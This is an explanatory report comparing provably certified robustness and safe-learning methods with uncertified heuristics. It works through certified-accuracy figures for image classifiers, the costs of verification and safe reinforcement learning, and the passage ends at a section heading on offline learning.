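# Do certified safety methods lose out to uncertified heuristics in practice?

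## What is a certified safety method, and what would it mean for one to lose out?

Machine-learning systems are programs that engineers fit to data instead of writing rule by rule. They label images, recommend treatments and steer robots, and they sometimes fail in ways their makers did not foresee. Noise too faint for a person to notice can make an image classifier return the wrong label, and a robot that learns by trial and error may break something while learning. Engineers can test such a system, fix the failures they find and release it when the results look good. Alternatively, they can try to prove mathematically that a specified kind of failure cannot happen, or that it happens with at most a stated probability.

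A certified method comes with such a proof, under stated assumptions. The proved statement is called its certificate and may cover one input, one policy or a whole system. An uncertified heuristic is a method that has only tests and experience as evidence of its safety. How a system was trained does not determine which of the two it is. Li, Xie and Li (2020), in *SoK*, a survey of proved robustness in neural networks, point out that verification programs can sometimes prove high robustness for small networks trained with purely empirical defenses.

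*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024), a position paper in favor of provable methods, argues that tests are not enough because testers can search hard and still miss a serious failure. Its example is ChatGPT, whose users got around its safeguards within a day of its release, despite months of detailed evaluation. The paper accepts that extensive testing can support an estimate of the failure rate. If a self-driving car covers a million miles without the test driver stepping in, it says, the car's failure rate is probably below one per million miles. That estimate is a little generous, because a car that averages one failure per million miles still has a 37% chance of completing its first million without one. The usual 95% upper bound after n miles without a failure is about 3/n, which here means three failures per million miles. Even this bound holds only while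 road conditions stay the same, and other drivers may become more aggressive around such cars once they are used to them.

### What a certificate contains

Every certificate has a property, a set of assumptions and a confidence level.

The property is an exact statement of what must not happen. In *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, the report on a yearly contest between verification programs, Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) define it as a pair of conditions, a region of inputs and a requirement that the output must meet for every input in that region. One of their benchmarks has ten properties for a family of 45 small networks that advise aircraft on turns to avoid collisions. Someone has to write the property in mathematics before anyone can prove it. This is easy for "the label does not change" and very hard for "the chatbot never gives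 harmful advice" because, as Dalrymple and colleagues note, whether advice turns out to be harmful can depend on many kinds of facts about the world.

The assumptions are what the proof takes as given, such as the size of the attacker's changes, the physics of the robot, or how the data was collected. Brunke, Greeff and colleagues (2021) stress in *Safe Learning in Robotics* that a safety guarantee can come only from the assumptions and structure in the formal problem statement. If an assumption fails, the certificate no longer holds, although the system may still behave well.

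The confidence level is either certainty or a probability. A deterministic certificate has no exceptions within its assumptions, while a high-probability certificate allows a few. Two methods with the same probability can offer quite different guarantees, depending on where the chance comes in. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (2019) treats a classifier that takes a vote over many noisy copies of each image. Because the procedure can sample only finitely many copies, it may certify an image wrongly, with probability at most α. At α = 0.001, one should expect no more than one false certificate in 1,000 images. *Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?* (Mangal, Leino and colleagues, 2023) reports that this confidence of 99.9% is also the usual minimum for a public leaderboard. For a policy learned from records, the chance lies in the records, and an unlucky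 data set can yield a policy that is bad every time it runs. For a robot in gusty wind, the chance lies in the wind, and a 95% guarantee may mean that one run in twenty goes wrong.

A verifier is the program that looks for the proof. It is sound if it never certifies something false, and complete if a real counterexample exists whenever it does not certify. Only soundness is essential, because a certificate from an unsound verifier is worthless. The contest that Ladner and colleagues report scores accordingly, with 10 points for a correct answer, nothing for running out of time, and minus 150 for a wrong answer. Complete verification of neural networks is NP-complete, so the running time of every known method grows impractically fast in the worst case. Incomplete verifiers are faster because they use conservative approximations, but they fail to certify many inputs that are fine. When an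 incomplete verifier returns "not verified", the network may be weak, or the verifier may have failed to find a proof that exists.

In engineering, "certification" usually means an authority's permission to operate rather than a mathematical proof. Dalrymple and colleagues use the word that way when they mention the safety certification of aircraft, nuclear plants and medical devices. This report uses "regulatory approval" for that permission, because a method can have either proof or approval without the other. An authority can approve a machine based on tests and inspections alone. It is also possible to prove all ten properties of a collision-avoidance network that no authority has allowed on board an aircraft.

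### Three settings

The most studied case is an image classifier under attack. Mangal and colleagues reproduce the standard illustration, a photograph of a panda that a network labels "gibbon" after an attacker adds a little noise. The theory limits the size of the attacker's change to a perturbation radius ε, measured by a rule called a norm. Under the ℓ∞ norm, a radius of 8/255 lets every color value of every pixel move by up to 8 of its 255 steps. The ℓ2 norm is straight-line distance, so a few pixels may change a lot if the rest hardly change. A network F is robust at an image x if F(x′) = F(x) for every x′ within ε of x. An attack searches that region for a counterexample. A verifier tries to prove that there is none by showing that the correct label's score stays above every other label's score throughout the region.

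Offline reinforcement learning uses a fixed set of recorded data, with no new trials, to learn how to make a sequence of decisions. At each step, the learner chooses an action (such as a dose) in the current state (such as a patient's condition), a reward scores the result, and the state changes. A policy is a rule for choosing actions in each state. Its value, J(π) = E[Σ γᵗ rₜ], is the expected total reward from following it, usually with later rewards discounted by a factor γ between 0 and 1. Jiang and Xie (2025), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces*, list clinical trials and online education among the uses, because nobody has an accurate simulator of patients or students and experiments on real ones can do harm. The typical failure is a policy that looks good only because the records contain little about the actions it favors. Many algorithms use pessimism to counter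 this, which means lowering the estimated value of actions that the records barely cover.

A certificate in this setting commonly states that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the new policy has at least as high a value as the baseline, the existing controller that produced the data. *On Ensuring that Intelligent Machines Are Well-Behaved* (2017) gives the general pattern. The user chooses δ and supplies a function g that is positive when behavior is undesirable, and the probability that the algorithm returns a solution with g > 0 must be at most δ. For a comparison with the baseline, g is the baseline's value minus the new policy's. The main assumption is coverage, meaning that the data must include enough examples of the situations and actions the new policy would lead to.

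The remaining setting is safe exploration, where an agent learns by trial and must not enter unsafe states during the trials. An ordinary reinforcement learner starts out acting mostly at random and repeats its mistakes many times, which is harmless in a simulator but can do serious damage on a power grid. Brunke and colleagues distinguish constraints that hold at every step, constraints that hold with probability p, and constraints that the training only encourages. They place constrained-cost methods in the weakest group. These methods keep the expected total of safety costs under a limit, so a limit of one collision per hundred runs still allows that collision.

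*Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues, 2022) surveys methods at the strict end, whose guarantees cover both training and operation. Many of them use a safety filter, which checks each proposed action and replaces it if it could lead to an unsafe state. The check can rely on a control-invariant set, a set of states that the system can always stay within by taking allowed actions. An action passes only if every state it might produce is in that set. The filter is sound but not complete, meaning that it never passes an unsafe action but may reject a safe one. These methods apply only where there is a model that includes everything the real system can do. *A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions* (2025) recommends hard constraints where a single violation would be catastrophic, although they require accurate models and introduce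 some conservatism. It recommends softer constraints in simulation or where the system can recover.

Some methods offer an intermediate guarantee. *Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues, 2026) starts from a policy already known to be safe and lets the user set a tolerated level of risk. It then uses the safe policy's data to determine how far a more ambitious policy may depart from the safe one. The guarantee bounds the expected loss. When the loss is 1 for a violation and 0 otherwise, this bounds the probability of a violation, averaged over lucky and unlucky data sets.

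### Reading the two robustness figures

Comparisons between certified methods and heuristics go wrong most easily with image classifiers, because researchers report different quantities for each. Suppose a network correctly labels 900 of 1,000 unaltered test images, so its clean accuracy is 90%. Researchers then run every attack they have, and 700 images keep their correct label, so its empirical robust accuracy is 70%. A sound, deterministic verifier proves that 400 images are both correctly labeled and stable within the radius, so its certified accuracy is 40%.

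The network's true robust accuracy is the share of images that would survive the best possible attack. It includes the 400 certified images and excludes both the 100 that the network gets wrong without an attack and the 200 for which somebody has found a working attack. Nobody has broken the remaining 300 or proved them safe, so the true figure lies somewhere between 40% and 70%. The two percentages alone do not show how much of the 30-point gap is real weakness that the attacks missed and how much is real strength that the verifier was too loose to prove. For a fixed network, better attacks can only lower the upper figure and better verifiers can only raise the lower one.

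Now suppose that a rival network keeps 750 labels under the same attacks, but the verifier can prove nothing about it. The rival is five points ahead on accuracy under attack and forty points behind on certified accuracy. Its true robust accuracy could be anything from 0% to 75%. Comparing its 75% with the first network's 40% would therefore compare an upper bound with a lower bound.

In practice, brackets vary widely in width. The table collects some for CIFAR-10, a standard set of small color photographs in ten classes. In *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss*, Lai, Huang and colleagues (2025) measured their upper figures with AutoAttack, a widely used set of four attacks. They took the row for interval bound propagation (IBP), an older certified training method, from earlier literature. The upper figures for Ladner and colleagues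 count the images that a complete verifier proved plus those it left undecided after 1,000 seconds each.

| Network | Norm and radius | Clean accuracy | Lower bound (certified) | Upper bound | Width |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lai and colleagues, BRONet-M | ℓ2, 36/255 | 81.1% | 69.9% | 76.1% | 6.2 |
| Lai and colleagues, BRONet-M | ℓ2, 108/255 | 81.1% | 40.4% | 62.6% | 22.2 |
| Lai and colleagues, IBP | ℓ∞, 8/255 | 48.9% | 35.3% | 35.4% | 0.1 |
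| Ladner and colleagues, wide CNN-7 | ℓ∞, 2/255 | 85.4% | 60.3% | 74.6% | 14.3 |
| Ladner and colleagues, wide CNN-7 | ℓ∞, 8/255 | 57.7% | 34.6% | 35.9% | 1.3 |

The BRONet-M rows all describe the same network, and the uncertainty about its robustness more than triples as the attacker's budget grows. Almost no uncertainty remains for the IBP network, but it mislabels half of the unaltered images. A narrow bracket means that the network's robustness is known precisely, not that the network is good. Rows with different norms or radii are not comparable. Each certificate covers only one image, so applying a figure of 40% from 1,000 test images to new images from the same source adds a sampling error of about three points either way.

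### Three senses of "losing out"

A certified method can lose out by scoring lower on benchmarks, having fewer users, or being the worse choice when rare failures are taken into account. It can lose in one of these senses and win in another. Later sections discuss the three senses in this order.

In the benchmark sense, a certified method loses out when it performs worse than the best uncertified method on the same task. The difference is the performance gap, which may be measured in clean accuracy or total reward. The gap in robustness itself is harder to state because of the ceilings and floors described above.

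Whether practitioners use certified methods is a separate question from how well those methods perform. Mangal and colleagues, who favor certification, concede that certified defenses "are not widely adopted" and that practitioners deploy models they know to be vulnerable. A performance gap might explain this, but so might the amount of computation certificates require, or a lack of interest in the property they cover.

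The last sense needs a numerical example, because averages can hide rare disasters. Suppose a heuristic controller scores 100 in 995 runs out of 1,000 and 0 in the other five, while a certified one scores 95 every time. The heuristic wins on the average, 99.5 to 95, but loses on the 1%-CVaR, the average over the worst 1% of runs, by 50 to 95. Which measure should decide the choice depends on how much a failure loses. If the heuristic gains 10 units more per run and a failure loses 100,000, the heuristic is the better choice only if it fails less than once in 10,000 runs (assuming the certified controller's assumptions hold, so that it never fails). Showing that by testing, at 95% confidence, takes about 30,000 runs without a failure. If a failure loses only 100 units, the break-even rate is one run in ten, and an afternoon of testing may be enough to justify the heuristic.

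## How much accuracy does a robustness certificate cost an image classifier?

On CIFAR-10, at an ℓ∞ radius of 8/255, the best heuristic labels about 75% of the test images correctly under attack and 96% without one. The highest certified accuracy at that radius is about 40%, from a network with 55% clean accuracy. Most of this difference in robustness comes from the larger networks and far larger training sets that the best heuristics use, and only a small part comes directly from the proof.

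### Training against attacks

Ordinary training adjusts a network's weights θ to lower a loss L, which is high when the network gives the correct label y a low score. The main heuristic defense, adversarial training, lowers the loss on the worst permitted version of each training image x:

min over θ of E[ max over x′ within ε of x of L(f_θ(x′), y) ]

Finding the inner maximum exactly is as hard as complete verification, so adversarial training approximates it with an attack. The usual attack, projected gradient descent (PGD), starts at a random point within the radius. It computes whether a small increase in each color value would raise or lower the loss, moves each value a small step in the direction that raises the loss, and pulls back any value that has left the permitted range. After a few such steps, often ten, training updates the weights using the altered image. According to *Improving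 Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, 2026), each batch with M attack steps takes M + 1 times as much computation as in ordinary training.

PGD finds a change to the image that raises the loss, but not necessarily the one that raises it most, so adversarial training minimizes only a lower bound on the worst-case loss. A network can learn to resist PGD and still fail against other changes of the same size. RobustBench, a public leaderboard, therefore scores networks with AutoAttack and lowers a network's score if someone finds a stronger attack. One network that scored 75.3% under AutoAttack fell to 73.1% under an attack adapted to its unusual components.

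In April 2026, the top leaderboard entry for CIFAR-10 at 8/255 was a network trained with an additional 300 million synthetic images. It had 93.7% clean accuracy and 73.7% accuracy under attack. The leaderboard does not include a slightly better result from Wu, Song and colleagues in *Vision Transformers Beat WideResNets on Small Scale Datasets Adversarial Robustness*. Their largest network reached 95.8% clean accuracy and 75.0% under AutoAttack.

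Synthetic training data accounts for much of this. Wu and colleagues trained a smaller version of their network on CIFAR-10 images alone and got 77.2% clean accuracy and 56.9% accuracy under a 40-step PGD attack. When nine-tenths of the training images came from an image generator, the same network reached 94.4% and 73.8%, a gain of about 17 points on both measures.

### Training for a proof

Certified training minimizes an upper bound on the same inner maximum, a loss that no permitted attack can exceed. The simplest way to compute such a bound is interval bound propagation (IBP), which replaces every number in the network with an interval that must contain it.

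A network with two inputs and two hidden neurons is small enough to work through by hand. Let the inputs be x₁ = 0.6 and x₂ = 0.4, and let the attacker move each by up to 0.1. The hidden neurons compute a = max(0, x₁ + x₂) and b = max(0, x₁ − x₂), and the correct label's lead over its rival is a − b − 0.5. Without an attack, a is 1.0, b is 0.2 and the lead is 0.3. IBP then proceeds layer by layer:

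1. The inputs lie in the intervals [0.5, 0.7] and [0.3, 0.5].
2. The sum x₁ + x₂ lies in [0.8, 1.2] and the difference x₁ − x₂ in [0, 0.4]. Neither can be negative, so a and b have these same intervals.
3. The lead is at least the smallest a minus the largest b minus 0.5, which is 0.8 − 0.4 − 0.5 = −0.1.

The bound is negative, so IBP cannot certify this input, even though the network is robust here. Throughout the region a − b equals 2x₂, so the lead is at least 2 × 0.3 − 0.5 = 0.1. IBP's bound is lower because it treats the intervals for a and b as independent. It combines the smallest a, which requires x₁ = 0.5, with the largest b, which requires x₁ = 0.7, but x₁ cannot have both values at once. For this network, IBP can certify any radius below 0.075, half of the true limit of 0.15.

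In a deep network, the overestimates from interval bound propagation (IBP) accumulate from layer to layer, and after ordinary training the final intervals are usually too wide to prove anything. Certified training therefore computes the loss from IBP's worst-case margins between the correct class's score and the other scores. Lowering this loss favors weights that keep the intervals narrow, which restricts what the network can compute and lowers its clean accuracy.

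Networks trained with tighter bounds mostly turn out worse than those trained with crude interval bounds, although one might expect the opposite. Melis and colleagues mention one explanation from earlier work, that tighter bounds make the loss discontinuous and hard to minimize. Recent methods instead keep the interval bounds and reduce their influence on training by combining them with adversarial attacks.

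SABR (2023) uses PGD to find a damaging point, then computes intervals only for a small box around it, whose sides are a fraction τ of the full region's. MTL-IBP (2024) takes a weighted average of a proved loss and an attacked loss, α·L_ver + (1 − α)·L_adv. An attacker may be able to cause a higher loss than either method computes in training, so neither training loss is a valid bound. The certificates are still sound, because a verifier checks the full region after training.

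The weight α on the proved term of the loss gives a rough idea of how much the proof interferes with ordinary learning. For a closely related loss on CIFAR-10, Melis and colleagues set α to 0.01 at a radius of 2/255, which was enough to make the network verifiable. At 8/255 they needed to set it to 0.5, and clean accuracy fell accordingly.

### Smoothing and Lipschitz bounds

Randomized smoothing, the vote over noisy copies of an image, obtains its proof without looking inside the network. The noise is Gaussian with standard deviation σ. If the winning label has probability pA under this noise and the runner-up has pB, no change with an ℓ2 length below

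r = (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB))

can alter the vote. Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve. Suppose σ = 0.5, and 90% of the noisy copies come out as "cat" and 10% as "dog". Since Φ⁻¹(0.9) ≈ 1.28 and Φ⁻¹(0.1) ≈ −1.28, the radius is 0.25 × 2.56 ≈ 0.64.

The formula is based on the smallest change that could overturn the vote. An attacker's change of length d shifts every noisy copy by d. Among all networks that give "cat" 90% of the votes before the shift, the most fragile one separates cat from dog with a flat boundary at right angles to the shift. Its share of "cat" votes falls from Φ(1.28) to Φ(1.28 − d/σ), which reaches 50% when d = 0.64. Any other network that starts at 90% keeps its "cat" majority until the shift is at least this long.

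Nobody knows pA exactly, so the procedure uses a lower confidence limit instead. Even if the network assigns all 100,000 noisy copies of an image to the same class, the limit at 99.9% confidence is about 0.99993, which caps the radius at 1.9 for σ = 0.5. More noise raises the cap but hides more of the image, so clean accuracy falls. Each certificate also requires running the network thousands of times.

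Smoothing uses only the network's predictions, so it works for networks of any size. In the survey by Li and colleagues, every method that scaled to ImageNet (large photographs, 1,000 classes) was a form of smoothing, while the deterministic methods scaled no further than Tiny ImageNet (64 × 64 pixels, 200 classes).

The robustness proof for a Lipschitz-bounded network follows from the network's design. A function is 1-Lipschitz if its output never moves farther than its input. If every layer has this property, so does the whole network, and moving the image by ε in the ℓ2 norm moves the vector of label scores by at most ε. The difference between two scores can then change by at most √2·ε. If the correct label leads by 0.8, the certificate holds for changes to the image of up to 0.8/√2 ≈ 0.57. Computing this takes one ordinary run of the network, with no search or sampling. The drawback is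 that no layer can amplify a small difference between images, even though telling a cat from a dog may depend on one.

BRONet-M, Lai and colleagues' network in the earlier table, has this property in the ℓ2 norm. SortNet, a 2022 design, has it in the ℓ∞ norm, where each score moves by at most ε and the difference between two scores changes by at most 2ε.

### The figures side by side

The next table compares networks under the ℓ∞ norm. Its certified figures come from Melis and colleagues (including those for SortNet) and from *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos, 2026). Melis and colleagues developed AD-CERT. A dash means the source gives no figure.

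| Data and radius | Network | Clean accuracy | Under attack | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Wu and colleagues, ViT-L/2 | 95.8% | 75.0% | – |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | RobustBench, top entry | 93.7% | 73.7% | – |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Melis and colleagues, adversarial training | 73.6% | 42.0% | about 0% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Melis and colleagues, AD-CERT | 53.7% | 36.7% | 35.8% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Kaulen and colleagues, IBP | 51.0% | – | 35.4% |
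| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | SortNet | 54.8% | – | 40.4% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Melis and colleagues, adversarial training | 88.7% | 72.4% | about 0% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Melis and colleagues, AD-CERT | 79.2% | 68.4% | 65.1% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | Kaulen and colleagues, SABR | 82.0% | – | 64.1% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | SortNet | 67.7% | – | 56.9% |
| Tiny ImageNet, 1/255 | Melis and colleagues, adversarial training | 46.8% | 33.2% | about 0% |
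| Tiny ImageNet, 1/255 | Melis and colleagues, AD-CERT | 40.1% | 31.1% | 28.2% |
| Tiny ImageNet, 1/255 | Kaulen and colleagues, MTL-IBP | 39.8% | – | 30.7% |

The adversarially trained networks at 2/255 and 1/255 are small, so their results underestimate what heuristics can do. Every change within 2/255 is also within 8/255, so the large network by Wu and colleagues should keep at least 75% of its labels at 2/255 as well, ten points more than the best certified figure there.

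The networks differ greatly in size and training compute. Apart from SortNet, all the certified networks in the table use CNN7, a seven-layer design with about 17 million weights on CIFAR-10. ViT-L has roughly 300 million. Training AD-CERT at 8/255 took 4.4 hours on part of one A100 graphics processor. Wu and colleagues trained for 10,000 passes on a TPU v4-256, a block of 128 Google chips, at 3.18 batches of 1,024 images per second. If a pass means 50,000 images, their training took about 43 hours and used more than a thousand times as much compute as AD-CERT's.

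Proving that a network is robust takes computing time. Melis and colleagues spent 10 hours verifying the AD-CERT network at 8/255 and 72 hours at 2/255. Verification took longer at 2/255 because more images were close enough to provable that the verifier kept searching for a proof.

Heuristics also do better in the ℓ2 norm. BRONet-M has 62.6% accuracy under attack at a radius of 108/255 (about 0.42), while Wu and colleagues report 86.1% at the larger radius of 0.5, with 97.0% clean accuracy.

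No such comparison is possible for ImageNet in the ℓ2 norm, because the RobustBench tracks that *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) analyzed include ImageNet only under ℓ∞ and so provide no standard ℓ2 figure for accuracy under attack. The 2019 paper on randomized smoothing certified 49% of ImageNet test images at radius 0.5. *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!* (Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues, 2022) raised this to 71% by using an image generator to remove the noise that smoothing adds before classifying the image. These figures are much higher than those for CIFAR-10 under ℓ∞, but the attacker is also weaker in one respect. An ℓ2 change of 0.5, spread evenly over the 150,528 color values of a typical ImageNet input, moves each value by only a third of one of its 255 steps.

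### Robustness lost and robustness unproved

The certified figure of 35.8% is a lower bound on a small network's accuracy under attack, while the attacked figure of 75.0% is an upper bound for a large network. A fair test would train one architecture both ways and measure both networks under the same attack. De Bartolomeis, Clarysse and colleagues ran such comparisons in *How Robust Accuracy Suffers from Certified Training with Convex Relaxations* (2023). In most of their image tasks, certified training gave lower accuracy than adversarial training on both unaltered and attacked images. The certified networks in those tasks were therefore actually less robust, and better verifiers could not have closed the gap.

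The experiment by Melis and colleagues shows how large each part of the gap is with a newer method. They take an adversarially trained CNN7 as a teacher and train a second CNN7, the student, to be verifiable. The student sees an attacked image and has to reproduce the probabilities that the teacher assigns to the clean one, while an IBP term keeps its intervals narrow:

L = (1 − α)·KL(teacher on x ‖ student on x_adv) + α·L_IBP

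KL is a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities is from another. The teacher's probabilities give the student a finite target. With the plain label "cat", the attacked loss keeps falling however large the cat score grows. If the teacher assigns 70% to cat and 25% to dog, the loss is lowest when the student's cat score exceeds its dog score by log(0.70/0.25) ≈ 1.03, and a larger gap increases the loss. Melis and colleagues suggest that this smoother objective combines better with the intervals.

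The teacher and student share an architecture and are tested with the same AutoAttack, so the gap between the teacher's attacked accuracy and the student's certified accuracy can be divided into two parts. The drop in attacked accuracy from teacher to student estimates the robustness lost. The rest is the gap between the student's attacked and certified accuracy, which is robustness the student may have but the verifier did not prove. All figures in the table are percentages or percentage points. MNIST is a collection of images of handwritten digits, with gray values between 0 and 1.

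| Data and radius | Teacher under attack | Student under attack | Student certified | Robustness lost | Unproved | Clean accuracy lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 98.97 | 98.55 | 98.53 | 0.42 | 0.02 | 0.22 |
| MNIST, 0.3 | 93.83 | 94.64 | 93.98 | −0.81 | 0.66 | 0.58 |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 72.41 | 68.39 | 65.08 | 4.02 | 3.31 | 9.46 |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 41.99 | 36.69 | 35.84 | 5.30 | 0.85 | 19.86 |
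| Tiny ImageNet, 1/255 | 33.16 | 31.14 | 28.19 | 2.02 | 2.95 | 6.72 |

On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, a perfect verifier could add at most 0.85 points to this student's score. The student loses about 5 points of robustness and 20 points of clean accuracy, so for a small network at this radius, certification mainly reduces accuracy on ordinary images. At 2/255 and on Tiny ImageNet, better verifiers could recover around half of the robustness gap.

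On handwritten digits, the certificate reduces accuracy very little. At radius 0.3, the certified student is proven robust on 93.98% of the images, while the uncertified teacher has withstood attacks on 93.83%. The student is therefore slightly more robust on this test set, even if nobody finds a better attack on the teacher.

The loss in clean accuracy depends on which teacher is used for comparison. Melis and colleagues picked the one that produced the best student. Another of their teachers at 8/255 had 79.0% clean accuracy and 42.5% under attack, and measured from that one the loss is 25 points instead of 20. The teachers' certified accuracy of "about 0%" is also uncertain, because it rests on ten images each, none of which the verifier could prove robust within 1,000 seconds. Ten failures out of ten are compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true share of provable images of up to 26%,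 so the teachers' certified accuracy may be somewhat higher than the table suggests. The verifier was too slow to test enough images to find out.

The split also explains the 39-point gap between the large heuristic network's 75.0% and the student's 35.8%. About 33 of those points separate the large network from the small teacher, and neither has a certificate. The student is less robust than the teacher, which accounts for another 5.3 points. Less than one point comes from robustness that the student has but that was not proved.

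The 33 points come from larger networks, more data and longer training, which a certified method could in principle use too, so it is debatable whether to count them as accuracy lost to certification. But IBP's errors grow with depth, and attempts to enlarge these networks have not brought comparable gains. Kaulen and colleagues tried networks of five, seven and nine layers at 2/255. Wider seven-layer networks gave very strong results, but a five-layer one was still among the best for two of the four training methods. The shorter time limit for verification in this experiment may have favored the smaller networks. Anyone who needs a certified classifier today loses the 33 points whatever the cause, so I would count them against current certified methods but leave them out of any estimate of how much accuracy a classifier must give up to be provably robust.

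### Whole trade-off curves

Every certified training method has settings that trade clean accuracy for certified accuracy, but papers usually report results for only one choice of settings. If one network has 80% clean and 63% certified accuracy and another has 77% and 64%, neither is better overall, and different settings might have reversed their order. Kaulen and colleagues therefore compared methods by their Pareto fronts. A network is on its method's front if no other network trained with that method is at least as accurate on both measures and more accurate on one.

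The search trained 300 networks per method and benchmark, in three runs of 100. It varied the learning rate, the length of each training phase, the training radius, the weight of the proved loss and other settings together. After each network, it updated a statistical model that predicted both accuracies from the settings, then tried the settings most likely to extend the front. Complete verification of every network would have taken too long, so the search used fast incomplete verifiers and ran the complete verifier only on a selection of the best networks. The two kinds of verifier ranked networks almost identically at 8/255, but their rankings agreed only loosely for MTL-IBP at 2/255 (a rank correlation of 0.33), so the search may have missed some good networks there.

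Older methods had been badly under-tuned. For CROWN-IBP, a 2020 method that tightens the intervals at the network's output, the best earlier result at 2/255 was 67.6% clean and 57.1% certified. The search found settings that gave 76.3% and 60.9%. Some of the gain came from gradually shifting weight from the ordinary loss to the proved one, a feature that later researchers had dropped. On Tiny ImageNet, SABR rose from 30.6% clean and 21.0% certified to 40.6% and 28.9%. MTL-IBP's 30.7% there is also well above the 28.2% of the newer AD-CERT, so tuning an old loss carefully can matter more than switching to a new one.

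At 8/255, tuning mainly improved clean accuracy. All four methods contributed to the joint front, and plain IBP's best certified accuracy, 35.4%, was about the same as MTL-IBP's 35.3%. Kaulen and colleagues treat differences below half a point as noise, since retraining with a new random seed can produce them. A 2021 version of IBP already had 35.0%, and AD-CERT reached 35.8% in 2026. The only clear advance in certified accuracy is SortNet's 40.4%, which came from a different architecture. Under attack at the same radius, the best heuristics improved from 44.0%, for a 2018 network on RobustBench, to 75.0%.

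All these certified scores are probably too high, because researchers in this field commonly choose settings by their results on the test images, which favors settings that happen to suit those images. Kaulen and colleagues call this practice "clearly problematic" but followed it for comparability. To measure its effect, they repeated the search with a fifth of the training images set aside for tuning. At 2/255, every front from the repeated search was strictly worse on the test images, and at 8/255 nearly every one was. The certificates are valid, but the share of new photographs that receive one would be lower than the published percentages. Heuristics have the same problem to some degree, because Wu and colleagues also compared several settings by test accuracy.

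Verification took the most computing time at 2/255. With a limit of 1,000 seconds per image, it took 1,311 hours for the selected MTL-IBP networks and 1,585 for the SABR networks. A limit of 100 seconds cut this to 208 and 227 hours and left nearly the same networks on the front, because the verifier spends most of its time on images it never resolves. The shorter limit lowers the certified percentages a little, so it is better suited to choosing between networks than to reporting a final result for one. Kaulen and colleagues conclude that the field should aim for networks that are quick to verify instead of using longer time limits to gain extra points.

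Ranking methods by certified accuracy can also favor a network that is easier to verify over one that is more robust. In another experiment, Melis and colleagues trained AD-CERT and a rival, CC-DIST, from the same teacher at 2/255. AD-CERT had higher certified accuracy (65.2% vs. 59.8%), but CC-DIST had higher accuracy under attack (70.0% vs. 68.4%) and on clean images (81.0% vs. 79.2%). CC-DIST may be the more robust network but harder to verify. AD-CERT is still the better choice for a user who needs proofs, but a user who only wants a robust classifier has no clear reason to prefer it.

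### What robustness costs without a proof

Heuristic defenses also reduce clean accuracy, but comparisons between robust networks don't show this loss. Bunzel subtracted the clean accuracy of an undefended network from that of each of 186 RobustBench networks. The result depends heavily on which undefended network is the reference.

| Data, norm and radius | Average clean accuracy | Difference from the best undefended network | Difference from a similar architecture |
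|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞, 8/255 | 87.5% | −12.0 | −7.6 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2, 0.5 | 91.8% | −7.7 | −3.5 |
| CIFAR-100, ℓ∞, 8/255 | 66.6% | −29.5 | −17.5 |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞, 4/255 | 73.1% | −17.9 | −8.5 |

The last column is the better estimate of the accuracy lost to the defense itself, but it is approximate. Nobody has published undefended results for many of the robust networks' architectures, so Bunzel had to use a related architecture for 94 of the 184 matched networks. With exact matches only, the loss on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes instead of ten, shrinks from 17.5 to 14.0 points.

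The most robust networks on the CIFAR-10 list now lose less clean accuracy than they used to. The top ten are on average 5.9 points below the best undefended network, which has 99.5% clean accuracy, and the large network by Wu and colleagues is only 3.7 points below it. The certified networks SortNet and AD-CERT are about 45 points below it. A company willing to accept a few more errors on ordinary images in return for robustness could therefore consider the heuristic, but hardly a certified network at this radius. At 2/255, certified networks reach 82% clean accuracy, a loss of about 18 points.

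The only network that RobustBench marks as verifiably robust has the largest accuracy loss on Bunzel's CIFAR-10 list, at 54.8 points. This five-layer network from 2020 has 44.7% clean accuracy, 32.6% accuracy under attack and 32.2% certified accuracy, and it ranks 92nd of 99. SortNet's certified accuracy of 40.4% would be enough for 86th place, just behind a compressed network from 2021 that has 87.3% clean accuracy and no certificate.

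## When a policy is learned from recorded data, do proved safeguards beat practical ones?

In offline reinforcement learning, safeguards against actions that rarely appear in the data often improve the average result as well as the worst runs, so caution hurts performance less here than in image classification. A guarantee with a useful numerical bound requires far more data. In one 25-state example, a certified method needs nearly two million records of an action in a given state before it is allowed to start favoring that action. The leading neural-network methods have no such guarantee.

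### Why untried actions look good

Most offline learners estimate action values. The value Q(s, a) is the expected total reward from taking action a in state s and following the policy afterwards. The learner starts from a guess and repeatedly applies the update

Q(s, a) ← average of [ r + γ · max over a′ of Q(s′, a′) ]

The average runs over all records of action a in state s, r is the reward that followed, and s′ is the next state.

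Taking the maximum biases this update upward. Suppose ten actions in s′ are each worth 50, and each estimate has a random error with a standard deviation of 10. The highest of the ten estimates will average about 65, and the update passes the excess on to s and from there to earlier states. A learner that could act would soon try the overrated action and correct the estimate, but an offline learner cannot. *Is One Step Enough for Offline Policy Improvement?* (2026) describes how such errors spread through learning. Actions with few records have the largest errors, so they are the most likely to be overrated. Neural networks worsen the problem because they also produce values for actions that no record contains.

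Ordinary learning from recorded data can fail badly even in tiny problems. *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping* (Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes, 2019) used a grid of 25 squares with four actions. The baseline policy took some actions so rarely that even large data sets contained them only once or twice. Ordinary learning improved on the baseline on average but fairly often produced catastrophic policies, and more data did not steadily help.

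### Pessimism as a lower confidence bound

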